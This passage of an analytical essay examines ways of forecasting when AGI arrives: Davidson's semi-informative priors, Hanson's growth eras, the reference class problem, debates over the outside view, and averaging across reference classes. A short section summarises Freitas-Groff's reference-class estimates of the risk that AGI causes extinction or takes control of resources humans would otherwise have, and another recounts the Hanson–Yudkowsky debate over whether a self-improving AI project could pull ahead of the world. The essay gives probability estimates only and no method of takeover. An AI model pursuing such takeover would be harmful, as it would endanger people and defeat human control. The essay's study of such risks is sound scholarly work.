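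The upper limit based on transformative technologies assumes that history has seen two such developments and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. General AI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance of arriving in a given year should be lower than the chance that at least one of them arrives. Davidson admits that very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to that of general AI.

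Davidson uses the technologies of 2020 to check whether his method gives absurd results elsewhere. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the method will predict implausibly many breakthroughs. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in ten years, which gives his upper limit of 1/100 for the first-trial probability. The stricter limit assumes fewer than 0.25.

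AI Impacts estimated that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This is the best data Davidson has, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. His most relevant class depends on a short list of successes and a guess about how many failures are missing.

Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. (The 4% best guess in Epoch AI's visual summary of his report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, not in the first year.) In the online discussion, he acknowledged that knowing about the later failures might have influenced his range. That would make the range too low, because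 the same failures lower the estimate again through the formula.

Another argument against a high first-trial probability is that it makes past failures strong evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure raise that chance to 67% when the first-trial probability is 1/10, but only to 23% when it is 1/300. Davidson finds the larger increase implausible. With his central figures of a 1/300 first-trial probability and a 10% initial chance of impossibility, 70 failures raise the chance of impossibility to about 12%, compared with 89% under Laplace's rule.

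### Years, researchers or computing power

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years left, Davidson's chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

16/(299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4.2%.

This counts every year equally, whether ten people or 10,000 are working on AI. Davidson therefore also tries counting a trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grows by 1%. He bases this on an economic model of research,

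dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. If it is positive, progress makes researchers more productive. If it is negative, new ideas become harder to find.

If R is the total number of researcher-years so far and φ is less than 1, solving the equation gives

A = kR^(1/(1 − φ)),

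where k is another constant. Every 1% increase in R then produces the same percentage improvement in A. For example, if φ is 0.5, it raises A by 2.01%. Davidson assumes that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in researcher-years does too. That assumption gives early and late improvements equal importance, which is hard to verify without knowing what general AI requires.

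Davidson chooses the new first-trial probability by supposing that 1/300 a year would be right for a field whose total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. Such a field goes through about four trials a year. He estimates, mainly from the number of published papers, that AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so it goes through more than ten trials a year. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4% to 8%.

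His third definition counts a trial whenever the computing power, or compute, used to develop the largest AI system grows by 1%. To compare compute with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given image-recognition result by a factor of 44 over seven years. This is like doubling the compute 5.5 times, and total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. In his central version, he therefore counts five doublings of compute as much as one doubling of researcher-years.

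The forecast then depends on how much developers will spend. Davidson assumes that compute becomes 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the most expensive training run by that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate is about 10%.

He then raises this to 15% by considering how much computation biological brains perform. One of his hypotheses gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations. Another gives it an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of the computation performed by all animal nervous systems throughout evolution. This second hypothesis also rules out AGI below about 10²¹ operations, roughly what a brain performs in two weeks, so most of the growth in compute since 1956 does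 not count as failure to develop AGI. Davidson does not literally believe either hypothesis, and admits that using them departs from the spirit of his report.

His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are as follows:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
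| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gives each definition a weight of 30% and puts the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights according to how probable each option made the failures up to 2020. With his central figures and a 1956 start, that probability was about 82% under the calendar-year definition and 61% under the compute definition, so the compute definition loses some weight.

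The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More pessimistic inputs, including a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and no weight on compute, reduce the figure for 2036 to 1%. More optimistic ones, including a first-trial probability of 1/100 and most of the weight on a start date of 2000, raise it to 18%.

### The same forecast at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, the calendar-year version has six more failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance for the next year has moved from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of general AI in the next ten years is

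10/(299 + 70 + 10) ≈ 2.6%.

At the end of 2020, the chance for the following ten years was 2.7%, almost the same. Davidson's figure for 2036 was higher mainly because it covered 16 years instead of ten. AI has improved rapidly in the six years since 2020, but the calculation counts them as six more failures, the same as any six years in the 1960s.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021–2036, as of 2020 | Chance in 2027–2036, as of 2026 |
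|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In the yearly chance of 1/370, the prior contributes 300 to the denominator and the record contributes 70. The prior in Laplace's rule contributes only 2, so Davidson's central prior has much the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure to Laplace's rule. This makes the forecast more stable. Moving the start date from 1650 to 2012 raises the ten-year chance from 3% to 40% under Laplace's rule, but only from 1.5% to 3.1% with a first-trial probability of 1/300. However, the forecast now depends mainly on the judgment behind the 1/300.

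The researcher-year version gives about a 5% chance of general AI in the next ten years if AI research keeps growing at 11% a year. It could give much more if work by AI agents counts as research. The ratio reported for OpenAI is 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday. If that ratio held across the whole field and an agent's workday counted as much as a researcher's, one year would contain about 55 trials instead of about ten, and the chance of general AI in that year would rise from 0.5% to 2.7%. But an agent's workday may be worth far less than a person's, and Davidson's definition does not specify how to compare them.

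The compute version is more sensitive to recent events because it depends on how fast training runs are growing. Davidson's count ends with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Suppose the largest training run by the end of 2026 used 1,000 times as much. That would add about 700 failures to the roughly 4,100 accumulated by 2020, and reduce the chance of success per trial by about 6%. But if compute kept growing at the same pace for another ten years, there would be nearly 1,200 new trials, and the chance of general AI in that time would be about 9%.

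At that pace, compute would grow 100,000-fold in ten years. If it becomes cheaper only as fast as Davidson assumed, spending on the largest run would have to rise more than 5,000-fold. If compute grew only about 300-fold, there would be half as many new trials and the chance would be about 5%. If the largest run stopped growing, there would be no new trials and the chance would be zero, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

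A thousandfold increase since GPT-3 would also mean that compute had grown almost as much by 2026 as Davidson's $100 million scenario allowed by 2036. The largest run would be well past 10²⁴ operations, the point by which one of his biological hypotheses gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Passing that point without AGI would be evidence against the hypothesis, but not decisive evidence, because the hypothesis gave that outcome a 50% chance too.

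Davidson also calculated that his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. He used his 2021 forecasts of research and compute, so faster growth than he expected would raise the 4.6% figure.

### What the framework leaves out

Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956. Each year, this person learns how much research and compute has gone into AI, and whether AGI exists yet. They know what people knew in 1956 about other technologies, but hear nothing about advances in AI such as chess programs and chatbots.

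This means leaving out what AI systems can do, how researchers build them, how much work remains, and when experts expect AGI. Davidson did this to give forecasters a starting point they could adjust. Someone who arrives at 5% can then ask whether the evidence from AI research supports a higher or lower number.

He also says there is no point in using this approach to estimate a new iPhone's release date from past technologies if Apple has already announced it. The method is less useful, too, when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is advancing. So the more someone trusts AI benchmarks to measure progress towards general AI, the less weight they will give the 2.6%.

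The method also cannot represent a belief that general AI will probably arrive by a particular date. If forecasters are 90% sure that AGI needs between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations, they may want to spread their probability fairly evenly over that range. But treating each tenfold increase as a trial gives more than a 50% chance that 10²³ will be enough. The distribution has a long tail of very late dates, so keeping just 10% beyond 10⁴⁰ requires putting a great deal of probability near the beginning. Davidson recommends a different distribution when there is a credible end point.

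### Objections from reviewers and readers

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's summary, argues that no clear event counts as the first trial, and that even if one did, its chance of success would tell us nothing about later trials. The commenter calls the prior "useless" rather than semi-informative.

Davidson had addressed part of this objection in an appendix to his report. He argues that nobody has to believe that AI research really consists of separate trials with a fixed chance of success. One can instead start with a probability distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI will require, and treat the first-trial probability as a number that sets the distribution's shape. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then expresses the belief that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century of 1956. That belief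 is at least meaningful, although the commenter could still ask what justifies 25%.

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, thought it left out too many important details. In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he also complains about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them.

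Hanson's main objection is to the shape of the distribution. In Davidson's basic model, the first year of research is more likely to produce AGI than any other single year. Hanson points out that the true distribution might be a lump, with little chance of success at first and most of the probability in the middle. Builders working on a large building, for example, might finish in three years or five, but they will not finish in the first week. A model with its highest probability at the start could still get the median right but would misjudge the chance of finishing very early, so Hanson trusts such a model more for medians than for low percentiles. Davidson's main result, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, is a low percentile, and he gives only a 20% chance by 2100.

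Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as several separate achievements, all necessary. The chance of completing them all is very low in the first years, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. For a fair comparison, he kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same as before. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because the model moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. He found a similar but stronger effect when researchers have to complete the steps in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the basic model after about 50 years.

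These results answer Hanson only if the forecaster does not know how many steps remain. The yearly chance then doesn't stay very low, because after several decades there may be just one step left. If the forecaster knows that several steps remain, the chance can be much lower. In Davidson's example, each step has a first-trial probability of 1/2 and researchers have failed at it since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one step left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This assumes that success or failure at one step reveals nothing about the difficulty of the others, which Davidson considers unrealistic. He also accepts that his tests covered only a few kinds of model and do not settle the matter.

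In another review, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that the final probability in the draft they read, 7.3%, was far too exact for a vague question and inputs that depended so heavily on Davidson's choices. They recommended a wider range, or perhaps an imprecise probability, which represents a person's uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of a single one. On that view, picking any exact number, even one within a reasonable range, would be a mistake. A third reviewer, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, was also uncomfortable with using a single distribution.

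Davidson writes that only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful. But rounding 7.3% to 7% does not answer the objection, because the inputs he considers plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. Later, when a critic described all three reviews as strongly negative, he replied that the reviews by Halpern and by Hájek and Strasser were mostly about precision and the use of a single distribution, and did not claim that his estimate was too high or too low. His reading is fair, but a forecast can be badly overconfident without being biased in either direction.

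Other readers have drawn more modest conclusions. In its summary, Epoch AI interprets the report as showing that AGI this century is at least plausible and that the failures so far are not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. It also stresses how much the result depends on the choice of reference classes. A participant in a later online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls that Open Philanthropy's overall view around 2020 was closer to a median of 30 years until AGI. The participant attributes that figure to another Open Philanthropy report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need, and remembers Davidson's timelines as significantly longer.

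## Which past events are similar enough to count?

No rule determines which past events belong in the same class as general AI, and reasonable people choose different ones. Davidson compared it with ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build. Other forecasters look at the spread of farming and industry, or at inventions that suddenly broke a long trend. Even people who agree on the events may disagree about how to count the time between them. Depending on how they count it, they can use the arrival of farming and industry to give general AI a 5% or a 0.001% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

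### One dog, many classes

In 1866, the English logician John Venn described what is now called the reference class problem. Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and the outcome of interest may be common in some and rare in others. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who thought of probabilities as frequencies, later proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of estimating the chance that his neighbour's dachshund has fleas. If he knows the share of dogs with fleas and the share of dachshunds with fleas, he should use the figure for dachshunds.

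Reichenbach's rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs live to at least 12, but only 40% of boarhounds do. Flint is a dachshund, so he belongs to both classes, and Thorn has no figures for dachshunds alone. Reichenbach would have made no judgment. Thorn thinks it reasonable to put Flint's chance somewhere between 40% and 60%, although the true rate for dachshunds might fall outside that range.

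Making the class as narrow as possible doesn't help either. The narrowest class containing Flint is Flint alone, and the share of that class that lives to 12 is either zero or one. People can also rig a narrow class to get the answer they want. Thorn's example is a class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before 12, in which only Flint could reach that age. A sceptic could do the same to general AI by grouping it with alchemy and perpetual motion. Most people would reject both classes, but philosophers have found it hard to state a general rule that excludes them.

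It may seem that only people who define probability as a frequency have this problem. Alan Hájek, one of the philosophers who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that other interpretations have their own versions of it:

- On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, which brings back Ada and Byron's disagreement about how to divide them up.
- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a statement, so it depends on which evidence one includes.
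- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features define the set-up.
- Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they still have to choose which frequencies.

Some versions of the standard interpretations of probability avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist can require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, which leaves people free to give general AI a 1% chance or a 90% chance. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should use the resulting numbers as a guide. In medicine, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed treating probabilities for an individual patient as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities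 in the Individual Case* that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations matter.

Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Textbooks usually start with the plain probability of an event, P(A), and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek thinks we should start with the conditional probability instead. On this view, Flint has a 60% chance of reaching 12 given that he is a small-breed dog and a 40% chance given that he is a boarhound. These statements don't contradict each other, and there is no further fact about his "real" chance.

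This deals with what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem, but he concedes that an epistemological one remains. Flint's owner, deciding whether to buy 12 years of pet insurance, still needs to know which condition to use. No other dog fits everything the owner knows about Flint, so the natural choice of using all of it leaves no other dogs to count. Likewise, no other technology fits everything we know about general AI.

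### Why thousands of predictions are easier than one

Insurers and hospitals face the same problem with every customer and patient, yet it does them little harm. Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain why in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They consider statistical models that give each person a probability, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within 12 weeks. They show that when two such models fit the data equally well but disagree about thousands of patients, the disagreement provides a way to test the models.

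Suppose two models often differ by more than five percentage points. The hospital takes the patients for whom they differ this much and splits them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher number. At least one group must be fairly large. Say it contains 3,000 patients, and the first model predicts on average that 40% of them will return while the second predicts 20%. The hospital then counts how many did return. The actual rate can't be close to both predictions, so at least one model must be wrong about this group. If 22% returned, the first model is badly wrong, and lowering its predictions for the group will make it more accurate overall.

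The hospital can repeat this until the models rarely disagree. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. In one example, Roth and Tolbert start with two fairly accurate models and want them to agree to within five points for 95% of patients. This takes roughly 34,000 cases, however much information the hospital has about each patient.

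A single prediction cannot be tested by comparing its probability with an observed frequency, because the event either happens or doesn't. Laplace's rule gives general AI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and Davidson's central prior gives 2.6%. If general AI doesn't arrive by then, that will be weak evidence for Davidson's figure, under which non-arrival is only about 1.1 times as likely as under Laplace's. Arrival would favour Laplace's figure by a factor of nearly five, but would come too late to help with the forecast.

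Forecasters could try to create the missing scale by predicting the arrival of hundreds of technologies with the same method. That would expose a method too optimistic about technologies in general. But Roth and Tolbert's procedure only makes models agree about most cases, and general AI is unusual enough to be among the few on which they may still differ.

### Where the outside view works

People planning a project usually think about its details, such as the tasks, the people and the likely obstacles. This is now called the inside view. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended also asking how similar projects had turned out, which is now called the outside view.

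Kahneman often described helping to write a textbook for Israeli schools. His team guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had all taken at least seven years, but he had not considered this when making his own guess. The book took eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo compare the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the project, with the outside view, which forecasts from the results of similar projects. In a 1993 essay quoted in Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, they write that if people apply both methods equally well, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate."

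Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, developed this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, checks how far their costs differed from the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. About nine in ten had cost more than planned, and the average overrun for rail was 45%. British government guidance from 2004 used such data to recommend increases to the estimates for new projects. If planners expected a railway to cost £100 million, they needed a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it and £157 million for an 80% chance.

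Forecasting tournaments about world politics also provide evidence. In those run by Tetlock and his colleagues, a training course of about an hour made people's forecasts roughly 6% to 11% more accurate. The course taught them to look for comparison classes, but it also covered other techniques, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the outside view.

Railways suit this method for much the same reasons that drivers suit a car insurer. Planners' errors also tend to go in one direction, so a simple correction helps. No general AI project has been finished, and it is unclear whether people who study the details tend to expect general AI too early or too late. One could check how past predictions about AI have fared, but a class of predictions gives little evidence about how hard general AI is to build.

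### Farming, industry and the next transition

Hanson, the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, compares machine intelligence to farming and industry. He thinks economic growth became much faster with each of them, and that machine intelligence could cause a third such transition. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits this idea to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates are based on population and assume that most people lived near subsistence.

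An economy in which output doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially. Hanson models history as several exponential economies, each starting small inside the one before and eventually overtaking it. To combine an old economy of size x with a new one of size y, he uses the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

The number *a* controls how sudden the change is. If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two economies' outputs. If *a* is very large, total output is the larger of the two, so growth speeds up abruptly when the new economy overtakes the old one. Hanson's best fit gives 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which spread more gradually and also helped farming.

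| Era | Time for output to double | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

Hanson estimates when the next transition might come by treating each past era as a sample of how many doublings an era lasts. If industry lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would already have ended, in 1996 or 1976. He also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponential economies, including an extra one between farming and industry, which gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066. The date moved to 2162 when he compared industry with the growth of animal brains before humans, which he counts as an earlier era.

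All these dates come from nearly the same data, and the two models fit it almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. A third curve, in which growth accelerates continuously, fitted less well and reached infinite output in 2004. Hanson's preferred model implied that the world economy was gradually moving from a doubling time of about 15 years towards one of about six, with the faster growth becoming dominant in 2020. World output has instead grown at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years.

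Hanson's later article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), uses rounder numbers. He counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so by his count another transition is "already overdue". If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, he would expect the transition by around 2075. But at his rounded figure of 15 years per doubling, six more doublings would take until about 2098.

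Hanson's estimate of how fast the economy would then grow has a similar problem. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which better fits the six-year doubling time in his earlier model.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson instead looks at the supply of and demand for investment, and concludes from historical trends that fast growth might begin in about 150 years. In a blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he returns to counting doublings and expects a transition within about a century.

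### From two transitions to a ten-year chance

To get a probability rather than a date, we can treat Hanson's two transitions as events in a record. Sevilla and Erdil's rule needs no virtual success here because the record contains two real ones. The chance of at least one more event is 1 − (1 + t/T)⁻², where T is the length of the record and t is the length of the forecast period.

Suppose first that time is measured in years. T is then about two million, t is ten, and the chance of a transition in the next ten years is 0.001%. But Davidson's objection to counting ancient years in full applies here too, and Hanson's argument suggests measuring time in doublings of output instead. Hunting, farming and industry have so far had about nine, seven and eleven doublings, so T is 27. At 15 years per doubling, the next ten years contain two-thirds of one. The chance is then

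1 − (1 + 0.67/27)⁻² ≈ 5%.

With the slower growth of recent decades, the answer is about 3%. Changing the clock has multiplied it by several thousand, even though the events are the same. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives the same result in months as in years, but it doesn't settle whether to count years or doublings, because a doubling takes a different number of years in different eras. One could also count human lives, since Hanson notes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, another of his blog posts, that roughly similar numbers of people have lived in each of the three eras.

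The 5% also depends on the assumption that a transition is equally likely during any doubling. If eras last for a similar number of doublings, as Hanson suggests, a transition would be more likely now, because the industrial era has already lasted for more doublings than either earlier era. But with only two completed eras to compare it to, its length could just as well mean that the number of doublings varies a lot between eras.

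All of this is about a change in economic growth, which is a different event from the arrival of general AI. Hanson connects the two by arguing that an improvement in one sector, such as energy or transport, affects the whole economy too little to cause such a change. Human labour matters in every sector, and wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace it would be a plausible cause of the next transition. In 2008 he expected these machines to be computer copies of individual human brains, and he thought AI designed from scratch was unlikely to arrive soon. General AI might arrive years before growth speeds up, or growth might speed up for another reason. A forecaster who uses the 5% for general AI is assuming that the two will happen at about the same time.

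### Sudden jumps and long searches

Researchers at AI Impacts studied smaller breaks with the past. They searched several dozen measures of technological progress, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, for inventions that produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. They found ten clear examples. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, and the first nuclear weapons in 1945 were vastly more powerful for their weight than earlier bombs.

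Ten examples are enough to show that such jumps happen, but they are hard to turn into a base rate because the researchers looked partly at trends where they already suspected a jump. A rate would help estimate how much warning people would get before general AI, though not when it would arrive. Someone who thinks current systems are decades away from general AI on present trends should allow some chance that one invention will close the gap at once. But the causes differ even within this class, since nuclear weapons resulted from a physical discovery and ships are limited mostly by what someone is willing to pay for.

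Davidson's 1/300 comes mainly from another class, inventions that a research field spent a long time seeking. Here is what the different comparisons imply:

| Comparison | Record | Chance of general AI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, counted in years | Two transitions in two million years | 0.001% |
| Farming and industry, counted in doublings | Two transitions in about 27 doublings | 5% |
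| Technologies sought by a research field | Davidson's central prior, then 70 failures | 2.6% |
| Sudden jumps in technology | Ten large jumps in several dozen trends | None |

### Do such comparisons carry any weight?

Hanson debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. They mostly argued about what would happen once machines became good at improving themselves. Hanson thought the effects would spread through the whole economy, as those of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project might quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

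Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's comparison mainly because the causes differed. Farming and industry changed how people lived and worked, but the human brain stayed much the same. An AI that improved its own design would change the thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky therefore saw no reason why the growth rates of earlier eras should limit what such a system could do. He accepted that the outside view works when a new case is like the old ones, as a new railway is, but he thought that applying it to a case with different causes was only loose analogy.

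Hanson replied that anyone can make up a theory about why the next case will be different. He wanted forecasters to rely on ideas that had already proved useful in many cases. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation far more than anyone had tested a theory of self-improving machines. In his 2008 article, he admitted that it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue, but thought it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see."

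Hanson and Yudkowsky each make a better case against the other's method than for their own. Hanson is right that Yudkowsky's theory had no record of successful predictions. But Hanson's model of growth eras has hardly any record either, since he chose it after seeing both transitions, and its one testable implication for the following decades was wrong. Yudkowsky's objection is also weaker when applied to the date general AI arrives than to the speed of change afterwards. Until someone builds a machine good enough to speed up research by improving itself, human researchers with ordinary brains do most of the work. That was a fair description of 2008, but it is less true now that AI systems write much of the code at the companies developing them.

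Yudkowsky later complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments, by naming a reference class and treating any discussion of the details as a sign of bias. The other side can then name a different class, which leads to what critics call "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff responds that a reference class should be the start of a discussion. He also thinks that some classes are clearly more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

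### What people mean by the outside view

Part of the disagreement may be about words. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the term has come to cover too many different methods. He had earlier written a detailed summary of the research on good forecasting and urged people to use the outside view more. He later noticed that he and others were applying the name to reference class forecasting, but also to using analogies, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for known biases, combining several rough models, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds weird.

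The evidence for one of these methods does not automatically support the others. Flyvbjerg's data on railways are a reason to consult data about similar projects, but not to dismiss a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. When both are called "the outside view", people can end up trusting the second because of evidence for the first. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead. He does not object to the methods themselves. Some readers who found the old distinction useful thought that permanently banning the term went too far.

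Kokotajlo begins his post with an exchange about AGI "takeoff", a period of very rapid progress once AGI exists. One person thinks we can only understand a takeoff through the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. The other thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. The second person is right about reference class forecasting, which needs a record of similar cases. The first might be defending something weaker, such as using a rough analogy when nothing better is available.

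Hanson's work mixes three of these methods. He extrapolates a trend when he multiplies today's growth rate by 60 or 250. He uses a reference class when he counts doublings per era, though the class has only two completed members, or three with brain growth. He relies on an analogy when he treats brain growth as comparable to economic growth. We should trust the three steps to different degrees, and calling them all "the outside view" makes that harder to see.

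### Does averaging over classes help?

If no reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several and average the results. Freitas-Groff tried this in 2023 to estimate the risk that superhuman AGI causes human extinction or takes control of resources that humans would otherwise have. His figures don't estimate when general AI will arrive, but his exercise, which he describes as rough, is a good test of the method because it covers many classes and he shows how he combined them.

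Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1/10,000 to 1/6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. The following table gives his average risk over 50 years within each class. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers. He calculates the geometric mean with odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

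| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent or invasive one | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidents involving current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

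The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than 100. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest numbers, while very low numbers can greatly lower a geometric mean. For two classes giving 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. Because of this replacement, the geometric mean for current AI systems can be higher than the arithmetic mean, which is impossible when both use the same numbers.

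Judgment also affects the numbers that go into the average. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior for that class and gets estimates from 0.6% to 6.3%. The prior gives 6.3% after about seven inventions without an extinction and 0.6% after about 80. The range is wide because he counts both broad categories of invention and individual ones. As with years and months of research, the estimate depends on what counts as one trial.

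We can do the same with the three ten-year figures for general AI in the earlier table, 0.001%, 5% and 2.6%. Their arithmetic mean is 2.5% and their geometric mean is 0.2%. If we leave out the first figure on the grounds that Stone Age years should not count in full, the arithmetic mean rises to 3.7% and the geometric mean to 3.5%. We still have to decide which classes are reasonable when we average, and with a geometric mean that decision changes the answer by a factor of 15.

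The rules of probability give a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here. If a forecaster is one-third confident that each class is the right one, and each figure is the right probability given its class, then the overall chance is 2.5%. Forecasters sometimes use geometric means to combine several people's opinions, but that is a different task. The weights of one-third are themselves degrees of belief, however, and we can't determine them from any record of past cases, so they raise again the epistemological problem that Hájek left unsolved.

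An average can also obscure how little evidence supports it. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to what happens to other species when a more intelligent one appears. Of the large-animal genera he considers, around 67% died out shortly after humans arrived. He divides this by the four living genera of great apes to get 17% if humans are typical of great apes, and by 72 to get 0.9% if they are typical of primates. As far as he knows, no other primate has caused any extinctions, so all three numbers come from a single species and differ only in his assumption about how unusual humans are.

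## What does the single evolution of human intelligence show?

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence that engineers will soon do the same than some people think, because we would observe that one success however unlikely it was. Details of how and when intelligence evolved partly avoid this problem and make a few kinds of difficulty less likely, but they don't help much in estimating the chance of general AI in the next ten years.

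### From evolution to engineering

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued in the 1970s that evolution's success should make people confident about AI. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought animal brains likewise showed that intelligent machines were possible. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument briefly in 2010, saying that evolution produced human intelligence by purely mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long.

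Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this reasoning into four claims. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution. The third is that if it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. The fourth is that if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first claim and are willing to grant the fourth, but they question the second and third.

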